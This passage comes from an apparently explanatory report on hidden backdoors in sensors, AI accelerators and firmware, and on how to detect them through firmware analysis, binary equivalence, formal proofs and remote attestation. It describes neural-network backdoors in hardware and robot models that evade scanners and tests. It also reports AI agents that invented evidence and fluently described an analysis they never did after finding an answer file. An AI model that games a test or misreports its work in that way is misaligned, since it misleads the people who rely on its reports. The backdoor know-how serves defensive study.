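A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains the trigger. A sticker is an unreliable trigger because its position in the frame changes from one photograph to the next, and the attack often fails if the trigger moves slightly. A compromised camera can put the trigger in the same pixels every time.

*Experimental Study of Fault Injection Attack on Image Sensor Interface* (Oyama, Okura and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates an attack that triggers a backdoor in a neural network by adding a mark to the image on its way from the sensor to the processor. The network recognised handwritten digits and ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer. The attackers connected two signal sources to the wires between the sensor and the processor. The signals usually cancelled each other out, so the image arrived unchanged. To add the mark, the attackers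 let the signals through while the chosen part of the image was passing. The backdoor worked 91% of the time, compared with 18% for conventional tampering with the input image.

The task was easy, and the researchers had direct access to the wires. But a board implant like the master's student's would have the same access, and different people could carry out the two halves of the attack. Whoever controls the camera needs to know only which mark to draw and where, not the network's parameters.

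Recent work on robots has widened the choice of trigger. Many new robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images, a written instruction and often the robot's own joint positions, and produces movements. *FlowHijack* (2026) poisons the training examples of such a model so that the trigger is the state of an everyday object or something in the background. Its demonstrations include a real robot arm. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, use the arm's starting position as the trigger instead of anything visible. They chose the position by searching for the smallest change that would still make the model misbehave.

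A compromised sensor can easily supply triggers of this kind. Sensors in a robot arm's joints measure its position, so false joint readings could activate the backdoor when the arm is not in the trigger position. Zhang and colleagues point out that a defender may inspect instructions and camera frames but treat pressure and joint data as routine internal signals.

Defences still lag behind these attacks. *TrustVLA* (2026) protects users who download a robot model and cannot retrain it. It examines the model's internals and modifies the camera image before each action. It is meant for triggers that occupy a compact area of the image. If a trigger cannot be separated from the objects the robot is working with, the defence aims to stop the robot safely but does not guarantee that it can finish the task. It does not cover triggers in the joint readings.

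### A Trojan in the chip that runs the model

Sensors that run their own model often use an accelerator, a circuit built for the arithmetic of neural networks. A Trojan in the accelerator can cause a wrong answer even if the reading is genuine and the model file is clean.

Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, in *Evil from Within*, hid a model backdoor in a commercial accelerator from Xilinx. The accelerator's maker does not know which model a customer will run, so the attack has to continue after the sale:

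1. Someone with access to the chip's design adds a dormant circuit that can replace a few numbers as they enter the chip.
2. After the chip is in use, the attacker extracts the model from one of the devices.
3. The attacker works out the smallest set of parameter changes that creates the backdoor.
4. An update, or a visit to the workshop, loads the changed values into the Trojan.

From then on, the Trojan substitutes the attacker's values whenever the accelerator fetches those parameters from memory. The copy in memory never changes, so the model still passes a cryptographic check.

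The hardware Trojan made a traffic-sign classifier read stop signs as right-of-way signs when a patch covered 6.25% of the image. The researchers did not need the original training data, only 30 of their own photographs of stop signs. In software, changing seven parameters was enough for 90% success. The accelerator rounds parameters to 8-bit numbers, which weakened the backdoor. With 30 changes it succeeded 78.15% of the time, and further changes raised this only to about 83%. The Trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and did not slow it down.

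A face-recognition model needed even fewer changes. In a software test, altering five of its more than ten million parameters gave a 90% success rate, which is a concern for anyone who uses cameras to control entry. In the accelerator experiment, however, the researchers used a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, and they loaded the false values by reconfiguring it. They did not build the hidden update channel that a fixed chip would need. A sensor's maker would find this step easier because it already controls the updates.

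*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor split between the model and the chip. The attacker is a manufacturer that receives the customer's model to install it and adjusts the weights of at most three neurons, the network's small computing units, so that they produce unusually high values when the trigger is in the picture. One Trojan circuit monitors only the few bits that show how large those values are. If all the values pass a threshold, another circuit adds a large number to the score of the attacker's chosen class.

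Without the Trojan chip, the altered model classified at most 0.6% of the triggered images as the attacker's chosen class. With the chip, the one-neuron version succeeded every time on four standard image datasets, and the three-neuron version succeeded between 93% and 100% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points. The attacker needs full access to the model's weights and about 100 sample images, although in one test the attack succeeded 70% of the time with only five.

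Some of the evidence that existing defences miss HAMLOCK is weak. Two tools that scan models for backdoors found nothing, but they also missed the conventional backdoor that the researchers used for comparison. The better evidence comes from two other tools that examine individual inputs and have access to the model's internals. They reliably caught the conventional backdoor but did no better than chance against HAMLOCK. This follows from the attack's design, because the researchers ran these tools on the model without the chip, where triggered images get the right label and there is no misbehaviour to detect. Retraining the model on triggered images did not help either, because it taught the model to keep classifying them correctly while the signal to the chip survived.

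The extra circuitry took up at most 0.1% of the chip's area and raised power use by up to 3.4% on the smallest design. These figures come from design software, since the researchers did not manufacture a chip. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security (*A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*) that he expects the mechanism to work on language models too, which the team is now studying.

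An attack can also work without a trigger in the picture. *FINN-Tro* (2026) describes accelerator Trojans that count how many times the model has run. One lowers the score of a particular class on every *N*th run, and another lowers it on every run from the *N*th onwards. In a security camera, the class could be "person". These Trojans don't change the model's parameters, so their designer may need to know little more than which output stands for which class.

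Attackers can also change the model's parameters in the memory of a working device. *FlipVLA* (2026) plants a backdoor in a robot model by flipping individual bits, without poisoned training data. Attackers can flip bits with Rowhammer, which reads parts of a memory chip so rapidly that neighbouring cells change value. A Trojan built into the chip makes its substitution every time, but Warnecke and colleagues consider Rowhammer unreliable and cite a finding that a single flip can take days.

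### Why a good test score does not rule out a backdoor

Test accuracy is the share of ordinary test examples that a model gets right. A backdoor lowers it only if the trigger appears in the test set. If one ordinary image in a million happens to contain the trigger, a test with 10,000 images has about a 1% chance of including at least one, since 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 0.01. If it did include one, the error would lower the score by 0.01 percentage points.

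The attacker also designs the backdoor to pass this test, because correct answers on ordinary inputs are one of the two conditions that define a backdoor. Any loss of accuracy can have an innocent explanation. In the traffic-sign experiment, rounding the parameters to 8 bits reduced the clean model's accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%. The backdoored version stayed at about 94%, so a customer would see only the usual loss of accuracy from fitting a model onto a small chip.

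Testing the finished device is better than testing the model file because it includes the chip and the sensor. It can expose a crude attack, such as a lens that lowers accuracy by eight points, but a Trojan that activates only after a million runs will stay dormant during a test of 10,000 images. Warnecke and colleagues suggest running the same inputs through the accelerator and a software copy of the model, then looking for differences. This requires many inputs, some of which must contain the trigger. Even then, a difference in outputs doesn't identify the trigger or the cause.

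Once the device is in use, a triggered error can pass for an ordinary mistake, as with the Harvard person detector. An investigator who suspects sabotage and recreates the scene may still see normal behaviour. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes a robot backdoor that requires a certain joint state, a visual trigger and a particular word in the instruction together. A different word switches the backdoor off again, even while the joint state and visual trigger are present.

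## What can analysing the firmware prove?

An analyst may find the code of a backdoor in the firmware without knowing its trigger, even if the backdoor stays dormant in every test. This is the main advantage of firmware analysis over testing the finished product. But finding no backdoor proves little if the analyst had only part of the code, or a different version from the one in use.

### From the memory chip to readable code

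The easiest way to get a firmware image is to download it from the maker, as VulnCheck did with Zbtlink's routers. However, the factory may install a different version, so the findings may not apply to the device in use. An analyst can read the installed copy through a debug port or by taking the memory chip off the board, as Claroty did with the Contec monitor. Reading the chip is more reliable than copying the firmware through the running device, because malicious firmware could supply a clean copy.

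Neither method reaches all the code. The Wi-Fi module and the image sensor may keep their own firmware in internal memory, and many microcontrollers can block outside reading. Some makers encrypt their update files, and the key is usually inside the device. The analysis therefore covers only the chips whose contents the analyst could read.

The analyst next unpacks the image, which on a camera usually holds a startup program, an operating system and a compressed set of files. Unpacking tools search for the byte patterns that mark the start of known formats. They can skip a section in an unfamiliar format without warning, so a careful analyst accounts for every part of the image. Encrypted sections are easy to overlook because they look like compressed data.

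The analyst can then list the software components and look up their versions in public databases of known flaws. This simple check could have caught the 2002 web server flaw in the Wansview camera. It works less well when developers copy and modify code. Britain's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which examines the Chinese company's telecoms equipment, counted the copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in the software for a 4G base station. Its Oversight Board published the results in 2019. One version of the software had 70 full copies and 304 partial ones. A later version had only six full copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. A tool that reads only version numbers would probably miss the partial copies.

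A component list is a poor way to find deliberate backdoors, because public databases rarely cover a manufacturer's own code. Keenadu's malicious library, which was disguised as a MediaTek component, could have appeared on such a list without raising suspicion.

### Following the code

To find an unknown function, the analyst has to read the program. A disassembler turns the bytes into processor instructions, and a decompiler tries to turn those into something like the original source code. The result is hard to read because the original names are gone and because, as Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) explain in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, compilers rearrange instructions to make the program faster.

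Nobody can read all of a camera's firmware this way in reasonable time, so analysts start with the operations a backdoor is likely to need. They look for code that opens a network connection, runs a system command or overwrites stored programs, and trace backwards to find where its instructions come from. They also check which server the update function contacts, whether it verifies a signature and who can start it. This kind of tracing uncovered the remote-control programs in Zbtlink's routers and the unauthenticated update function in the Contec monitor.

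Tracing can show that a device will run whatever a server sends, but not what the server will send in the future. An analyst who read Keenadu's firmware before its servers became active would have found the channel but not the advertising fraud.

The analyst can also run the firmware in an emulator, a program that imitates the device's processor on an ordinary computer. This shows which servers the firmware tries to contact and which files it changes. The analyst can also test the firmware automatically with thousands of inputs. But an emulator seldom imitates every part of a sensor, so firmware that waits for a missing image sensor may stop.

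Random inputs are also unlikely to set off a well-chosen trigger. A tester who tried a million inputs a second could need up to 585,000 years to hit a specific eight-byte value, whereas someone reading the code might notice the check for that value in an afternoon.

Firmware can also behave differently when someone is analysing it. The French security firm Quarkslab builds protective software that checks whether somebody is debugging or emulating a program. App makers use such checks to prevent tampering, but a backdoor could use them to stay inactive during laboratory tests. A test run with no suspicious traffic is therefore weak evidence that the firmware has no backdoor.

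### What a digital signature shows

Makers often sign their firmware. They compute a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and encode it with a private key that only they should hold. The device uses the matching public key to check that the fingerprint fits the file. If even one bit of the file has changed, the check fails.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved this exact file. It doesn't show that the file is harmless or that the signer knew everything in it, as the Keenadu case illustrates. Signatures protect against a stranger who alters the file on its way to the device, but the maker or anyone who tampers with the build can still get malicious code signed.

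### Can AI do the reading?

Reverse engineering is slow, skilled work, so an AI system that did it reliably would help operators who cannot hire a specialist. Grabowski and colleagues tested how well AI models do this in February 2026 with a benchmark called BinaryAudit. They took open-source network programs, such as a web server and a login server, added backdoors by hand and compiled them. They gave AI models the compiled files and free analysis tools, but not the source code. In most tasks, a model had to say whether there was a backdoor and, if so, where.

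The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. The researchers had not tried hard to hide the backdoors and thought a skilled person could spot them fairly easily. Across all models, 28% of answers on clean programs reported a problem that did not exist. For example, Gemini 3 Pro reported a command-running backdoor in code that only read a number from the program's settings.

One success and one failure show where the models have difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 found the backdoor in the web server within five minutes. It noticed that a library used a function for running system commands, and traced that function to code that took commands from an undocumented part of a web request. The job was easier because the backdoor function's name had survived compilation and mentioned a "debug header". In a program that assigns network addresses, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and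 saw that it ran a system command, but assumed this was a normal feature. It never checked where the command came from, which was a packet that anyone on the network could send.

In late November 2026, the top score on the benchmark's ranking page, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, was still 49%, shared by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also raised false alarms on 17% of the clean programs. If one firmware image in a thousand had a backdoor, it would raise about 170 false alarms per thousand images and miss the real backdoor about half the time. GPT-5.2 Codex, at its highest setting, scored 46% with no false alarms, so its reports deserve more attention. But the benchmark has only 33 tasks, and few of them use clean programs.

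A clean result from such a model should reassure an operator only a little. If the operator thinks there is a 10% chance of a backdoor, and a model with a 46% detection rate and no false alarms finds nothing, the chance falls to about 6%. The result would be even less informative if any backdoor were likely to be well hidden.

The leading models on that ranking date from February 2026 or earlier, so it probably understates what current models can do. The best evidence on newer models comes from SRE-Bench, a test of how well models work out what a compiled program does, introduced in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (August 2026). BinaryAudit's programs are public, so a model may recognise them from its training data. For SRE-Bench, experts spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 new programs, which they kept private, and made 262 compiled versions using 44 techniques for resisting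 analysis. The strongest of five models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 61.4% on average and fully solved 31.5% of the versions. A sensor maker's private code is more like these programs than like the code of a well-known web server.

Quarkslab tested obfuscation, which makes code deliberately hard to read, by asking AI agents to recover hidden text from obfuscated programs. The agents often succeeded, but in every case they copied out the relevant code and ran it separately instead of undoing the obfuscation. This method would help a defender recover a hidden server name, but it would help much less in determining whether the program contains anything else.

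The agents' reports were also unreliable. Several sessions mistook Quarkslab's protective code for spyware, sometimes with invented evidence, and the agents were as confident when wrong as when right. One agent found a file with the answers and fluently described an analysis it had never done. Quarkslab sells protection against reverse engineering, so it has an interest in finding that obfuscation still works, but it also published its own mistakes, including the answer file. An operator who uses an AI analyst should ask for the address of each suspicious function and have a person check it, though this check isn't possible when the report finds nothing.

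### Huawei's source code and the software in British networks

Firmware is easier to analyse when the maker provides the source code. Britain arranged this with Huawei through the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in 2010. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff had to hold the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and Ernst & Young audited its independence from Huawei's headquarters every year. It had 39 staff at the end of 2019. Sensor buyers almost never have a comparable arrangement.

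A review of source code is useful only if the equipment runs that code. To show that it does, reviewers must establish binary equivalence, meaning that the installed program was built from the reviewed source. In the simplest case, they compile the source themselves and get a file that matches the installed one bit for bit. HCSEC accepted files that were not identical, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected Huawei to be able to explain any differences easily.

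HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and failed because Huawei's headquarters was sending it only part of the source code. Huawei finished sending the full code in 2017. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2018 that all the new packages contained more code than the old ones, so the reviewers had been working from incomplete copies for years. By then they had also found that Huawei couldn't reliably get the same file when it built the same product twice.

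| Annual report | Product evaluations in the year covered | Binary equivalence | Board's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | One of four pilot products could be rebuilt consistently | Only "limited assurance" |
| 2019 | 39 | Impractical "at any useful scale" | Only "limited assurance" |
| 2020 | 42 | Verified for eight product builds | Only "limited assurance" |
| 2021 | 24 | Achieved for eight product builds | No overall improvement in software quality |

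The 2018 pilot worked for only one product, a piece of broadband equipment. A year later, no British operator had been able to install that version because it depended on other software versions they did not have.

The 2019 report traced the problem to the way Huawei built its software. The virtual machines still held leftovers from earlier builds, and some compilers could produce different output from the same source. Components with the same version number contained significant differences. HCSEC and the NCSC concluded that Huawei should redesign the build process from scratch, and that more work on matching individual files might be pointless.

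Huawei improved the process for some products, and by the end of 2019 HCSEC had verified eight builds. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* still described this as a special project for Britain, separate from Huawei's normal way of working, and the NCSC doubted that it would last. Britain's four mobile operators also used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software between them, and HCSEC had to analyse each one.

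The 2019 report stated that even a proven link between source and binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". Reviewers still have to understand the source code, which can be misleading. In Huawei's code, they found functions named as safe versions of a memory-copying operation, but a single line elsewhere redefined them to call the unsafe version. The board thought that some developers might be deliberately hiding bad practice. HCSEC also analysed the compiled program on a circuit board that handles public traffic, and found that about 11% of the direct calls to such copying functions went to unsafe versions.

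HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018. The NCSC didn't believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. That judgement is reasonable, but a deliberate flaw would have been hard to tell apart from so many accidental ones. In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, Huawei replied that finding the issues showed the arrangement was working, a point the board had also made.

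The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* recorded progress on binary equivalence "in line with expectations" and Huawei's promise to provide it for all officially released network products sold in Britain from December 2020. It is unclear whether its eight builds were the same as the eight from the year before. No later report appears to be public. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph story that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, had decided against publication. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Huawei kept its promise.

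HCSEC's experience is discouraging for sensor buyers, although a sensor has far less code than a base station and would be easier to rebuild. Buyers would do better to ask for repeatable builds before they buy. A maker with a clean, automated build process can offer them at little extra cost, whereas HCSEC spent years trying to add them afterwards.

### A compiler that inserts the backdoor

Binary equivalence assumes that the compiler can be trusted. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why this matters in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler that recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password while compiling it. The compiled program then has a backdoor that does not appear in its source code.

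A reviewer could find this trick in the compiler's own source code, so Thompson added a second step. People usually compile a new version of a compiler with the old one. Thompson's compiler also recognises its own source code and inserts both tricks into the new version. The attacker can then delete the malicious lines from the source, and every later version will still contain both tricks. HCSEC could have compiled clean source code with such a compiler, obtained a perfect match with Huawei's file and missed the backdoor in both.

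David A. Wheeler developed a test for this attack, which he called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It uses a second compiler from an unrelated source:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the program this produces to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler's installed file.

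The program from the first step has different bytes from the suspect compiler because another compiler produced it. But both come from the same source code, so they should behave the same way and give the same output when they compile that code. If the files match in the last step, the suspect compiler contains nothing that is missing from its source. Wheeler formally proved this and demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler from earlier work by Wolfgang Goerigk.

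The second compiler doesn't have to be perfect, but it must not contain the same trick. The test also needs the compiler's source code, and the compiler must always give the same output for the same input, which some of Huawei's tools did not do. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read that source. A sensor maker that uses a chip vendor's closed-source compiler can't run the test.

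### Why no tool can settle the question for every program

No scanner can correctly decide, for every piece of firmware, whether it will ever send data to an outsider. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

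No scanner can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever send a message to an outsider. If one existed, then for any program *P*, one could write a new program that first runs *P* in isolation, where it cannot send anything, and then sends one message to an outsider. The new program sends the message only if *P* finishes, so the scanner's answer would reveal whether *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

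The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, but a sensor's memory is finite. A device with *n* bits of memory has at most 2^*n* possible states, so in theory a tool could check every state with every possible input. A microcontroller with 256 kilobytes of memory has about 2.1 million bits. Its number of possible states has more than 631,000 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe, so an exhaustive check is infeasible in practice.

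An exhaustive check would also give an unhelpful answer for many connected sensors. If the maker can replace the firmware, one possible input is a correctly signed update, which can make the device do almost anything its hardware allows. The check would therefore find that every such camera could spy on its owner, even if its current firmware is harmless. To be useful, the question has to include conditions, such as that the camera receives no new update.

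Rice's theorem leaves room for tools that sometimes answer "don't know", and it doesn't prevent anyone from proving a property of one particular program.

### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for all the inputs the proof covers, whereas a test tries only some of them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how its AI model Claude did this for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. Such work had previously taken experts years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for testing open-source software.

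A separate program called Rocq checked each proof, so people can rely on the proofs without trusting the model that wrote them. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. The checker is also small enough for experts to verify. This makes a proof much stronger evidence than an AI model's report that it found no backdoor.

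RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") describes the method. Each library already had tests that fed it random inputs to look for crashes. Claude turned these tests into exact statements, then proved that 239 entry points, the places where outside data comes in, do not crash under the stated conditions. It also found bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. The proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V processors, in a simulated Linux environment.

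The proofs are about machine code, so they do not strictly require source code. They also avoid the compiler problem, since any trick a compiler inserted would be in the code being examined. But in practice the project relied on open-source software. The existing tests showed which inputs mattered, and Claude could repair a faulty library and prove the new version correct. With a sensor maker's closed firmware, somebody would first have to work out what each part does, a task that models often failed in SRE-Bench.

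The other requirement is a precise property to prove, and "has no backdoor" is not precise enough. Proving that a program never crashes doesn't rule out hidden functions, because a well-written backdoor doesn't crash. The remote-control program in Zbtlink's routers could have passed such a proof while running a stranger's commands. The property "no command from the network runs unless the owner has logged in" might exclude it.

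An auditor has to choose the property as carefully as they prove it. If an auditor had required the Contec monitor to contact only the addresses in its manual, the monitor could have met the requirement and still sent patient data to a university with no connection to the hospital, because the suspect address was in the manual. The auditor would have to require that the monitor send data only to a station the hospital has set up and authenticated.

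A proof about machine code also relies on a description of how the processor carries out each instruction. If a Trojan in the chip makes that description wrong, the proof is still mathematically valid, but the device may not behave as proved.

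## What can a device prove about itself from a distance?

Firmware analysis evaluates a single file. The operator of fifty cameras also needs to know whether they are still running that file, since an intruder or an over-the-air update may have replaced it. Opening every camera to read its memory chip is impractical, so engineers have designed ways for a device to check its own software and send evidence of the result.

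### Secure boot, measured boot and remote attestation

When a sensor starts, a small program loads a larger one, which loads the operating system or application. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) describes two ways to check these stages. In secure boot, each stage verifies the manufacturer's digital signature on the next one, and the device stops if a signature is invalid. In measured boot, each stage records a hash of the next one and then runs it, whatever the hash is.

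The record usually goes into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip, or into protected firmware that does the same job. Software can't overwrite the record directly. It can only extend it by the rule *new value = H(old value ‖ digest)*, where *H* is a hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *ESAU*). The final value depends on every stage in order, so a malicious program that the device has measured can't erase its trace without a reset.

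With secure boot, the device itself decides whether to run its firmware, and a distant owner does not learn the result. Remote attestation is a protocol in which a device sends a distant party evidence of what software it is running, and that party decides how to respond. The evidence may be the record from measured boot, but many small sensors have no such record and instead compute a new digest of their program memory on request.

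All these methods depend on a root of trust, a component that D'Onghia and Lioy describe as "always assumed to behave in the expected manner". In measured boot, it includes permanent startup code that measures the first stage. A chip maker or device maker supplies that code, and the device maker also holds the private key that signs the firmware. Anyone who stole this key could sign malicious firmware that every device would accept until the maker replaced the matching public key inside them. A powerful quantum computer could forge signatures without a stolen key, so D'Onghia and Lioy urge makers of long-lived devices to adopt quantum-resistant signatures now.

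### One exchange, step by step

The party that checks a device is the verifier, for example a server that the owner runs. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, describe the usual exchange:

1. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number, called the challenge.
2. The device computes a keyed digest, *h = MAC_K(challenge ‖ program memory)*. This is like a hash, but nobody can compute it without the secret key *K*.
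3. The device sends *h* to the verifier.
4. The verifier, which has *K* and a copy of the expected software, computes the same digest and compares the two.

If the challenge were always the same, malware could record a correct answer while the device was clean and replay it later. Without a key, malware or any other computer on the network could compute the digest from a copy of the clean software. A device that does not answer fails the check.

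The exchange is worthless if malware can read *K* or interfere with the calculation. The three main families of attestation differ in how they prevent this.

| Family | Protection | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Timing-based software checks, such as SWATT | No key; the verifier times the answer | Steady network delay; no faster computer helping the device |
| Small hardware additions, such as SMART and VRASED | A circuit guards the key and the attestation code | The chip follows its specification; nobody tampers with it physically |
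| Trusted execution environments, such as Arm TrustZone | The key and the code sit in an isolated part of the processor | The isolation works and the maker has configured it properly; nobody tampers with it physically |

Timing a memory check can reveal malware because, to stay hidden, the malware must redirect each read to a clean copy, which takes slightly longer. Over the internet, ordinary delays would mask this difference, but timing is the only option for devices already in use that have no security hardware.

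VRASED, built by De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, keeps its attestation code in read-only memory. A small circuit monitors the processor's signals and resets the chip if any other program tries to read the attestation key. While proving the design correct, the researchers found a flaw in SMART, an older system. SMART's designers had assumed that the instruction to disable interrupts took effect immediately, but there was a short delay in which malware could have stolen the key.

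VRASED has machine-checked proofs for its hardware, its software and the combination of the two. These proofs assume that the processor follows its specification and that the compiler translates the code faithfully. A hardware Trojan could violate the first assumption, and a compiler like Thompson's could violate the second.

TrustZone divides a processor into a "secure world" and a "normal world", and the hardware stops programs in the normal world from reading the secure side. Ordinary microcontrollers now offer it, so a sensor maker does not need a custom chip. However, *SMARM+* (Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon, 2026) cites studies in which attackers got in through poor configuration or weak key storage even though the hardware worked. Another option is a separate TPM, which Hsu and colleagues found for $0.20 to $0.80 each in lots of 4,000. That price is affordable for a camera but significant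 for a very cheap sensor.

### Malware that erases itself

A correct attestation response describes a device's program memory only at the moment of measurement. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) gives the example of a city's energy meters, which an operator checks once per billing cycle. An attacker could install software that reports false consumption and restore the original software just before each check. Every check would succeed, and a model that forecasts demand would receive a month of false readings.

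Checking at random times doesn't solve this, because the request arrives over the network, and malware on the meter can detect it and erase itself before the measurement begins. Security engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

A device can measure itself on a schedule so that the verifier can later collect the whole history of measurements, as in *ERASMUS* (2017). Malware can still infect the device and remove itself between two measurements. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon argue that measuring often enough to prevent this could leave a small device too little time for its normal work.

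RATA uses a small circuit to record when the program memory last changed, and software cannot alter this record. The attestation digest covers the record, so if the last change is later than the last authorised update, the verifier knows that the memory was modified, even if malware restored every byte. Cheap sensors rarely have a reliable clock, so a second version stores one of the verifier's challenges instead of a time, and the verifier looks up when it sent that challenge. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) explains that RATA can also speed up attestation, because the device can authenticate the short record instead of the whole program memory, so the time no longer grows with the size of the program.

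RATA does not detect attacks that leave the stored program unchanged, such as copying the cloud access token through the Wansview camera's web server flaw.

A network of devices has a similar gap. If the verifier checks sensors one at a time, malware could leave a sensor shortly before its check and hide on one that has already passed. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) addresses this by having all devices start their measurements at the same time.

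### Malware that moves during the measurement

Malware can also evade detection during a measurement by moving itself from memory that the device has not yet measured to memory that it has. The usual defence is to stop all other programs until the measurement ends, which is a problem for a device that must react on time, such as a brake sensor.

An earlier method called SMARM measures a device's memory in small blocks, in a secret random order, and lets other programs run between blocks. Malware may detect how many blocks the device has measured but not which ones, so its best strategy is to jump to a random block after each measurement. With *n* blocks, each measurement misses the malware with probability 1 − 1/*n*, so it survives a whole pass with probability (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*, which is about 1/*e*, or 37%, for large *n*. If each pass uses a new random order, the chance of surviving seven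 passes is about (1/*e*)^7, or less than one in 1,000. These figures assume the worst case for the defender, in which the malware fits inside a single block.

Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon tested the method on a development board with 512 kilobytes of program memory while another task had to run at a fixed rate. Blocks of up to 1,024 bytes barely disturbed the task, but blocks of 4,096 bytes cut its rate to about 30% of normal. Smaller blocks use more protected memory because the secret list of their order is longer. The list grew from 576 bytes with 1,024-byte blocks to about 13,000 bytes with 64-byte blocks.

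The improved versions, called SMARM+, work out the block order during the measurement instead of storing it in full. With 64-byte blocks, one version reduced the protected memory for the order to 1,024 bytes, but a pass took 9.3 seconds instead of 0.64. Another version stored no list and took 4.2 seconds. With 1,024-byte blocks, the original method took 0.49 seconds per pass, so seven passes would take about 3.4 seconds. A sensor that can spare 576 bytes of protected memory would gain little from the improved versions.

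Shuffling catches malware that tries to stay on the device. In this design, an ordinary program in the normal world receives the verifier's request and passes it to the secure world. Malware that controlled this program could erase itself before forwarding the request, so a careful designer would combine shuffling with a record of changes like RATA's.

### Checking 100,000 devices

A hospital group or a city may have thousands of sensors and rely on a cloud service to manage them. That service could misuse its access or report a compromised device as healthy. ESAU, a scheme by Hsu and colleagues, lets the cloud do most of the checking without giving it control of the devices.

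The owner first stores a secret in each device's TPM, which releases it only if the recorded software matches the approved version. During a check, requests pass down a tree of devices. Each device measures its firmware and combines its keyed digest with those from the devices below it, so the cloud receives one digest for the whole group. Each device running approved software also uses its secret to derive a new key for communicating with the owner. The cloud does not have the secret, so it cannot derive that key.

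The researchers timed the steps on a Raspberry Pi 4, which needed about 0.53 seconds, and used the results to simulate 100,000 devices. A full check took 3.2 seconds if each device passed requests to two others and 1.7 seconds if it passed them to eight. These times are probably optimistic, because the paper also reports 5.3 seconds for a single chain five levels deep, and a two-way tree of 100,000 devices has about 17 levels. If the combined digest is wrong, the cloud also cannot easily tell which device caused the problem.

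Hsu and colleagues suggest a full check every 30 to 60 minutes. In between, each device should check its own record every few seconds and report any change, but malware in control of the device could suppress the report. The scheme assumes that the owner sets up the devices in a safe place, that the TPM is trustworthy, and that the attacker uses only software.

### Signed readings

Attestation covers a device's software, not the readings it sends to an AI model. The device can attach to each reading a keyed digest computed over the reading, the device's identity and a counter that always increases, which lets the receiver detect changed, forged or repeated readings. *Resource-constrained Remote Attestation of Smart Meters Using Merkle Trees* (Shakiba, Ghaeini and Dorri Nogoorani, 2026) proposes this for electricity meters. The meter collects its measurements inside TrustZone and must pass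 attestation before it sends them.

Because the meter and the utility's server share a key, the utility could create a valid digest for a reading the meter never took. The digest would therefore not settle a dispute over a bill. A digital signature avoids this because only the meter needs the private key, but it requires more computing power. Shakiba and colleagues chose the shared key to keep the meter cheap.

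For attestation, the meter hashes its important data in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains, a structure called a Merkle tree. It then sends a keyed digest computed from both that value and the server's challenge. The data include the device's identity, settings and software version. The paper does not list the program code among them, so an altered program that left those entries unchanged might pass. In tests on a simulated device, the process took 3.9 seconds with 128 data items and 27.1 seconds with 1,024.

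Shakiba and colleagues state that they trust the manufacturer and the process that installs the keys, and they see transport and installation as the main remaining danger. That trust is reasonable for a utility that fears dishonest customers and outside hackers, but the scheme offers little protection to a buyer who suspects the manufacturer.

### A lock on the sensor

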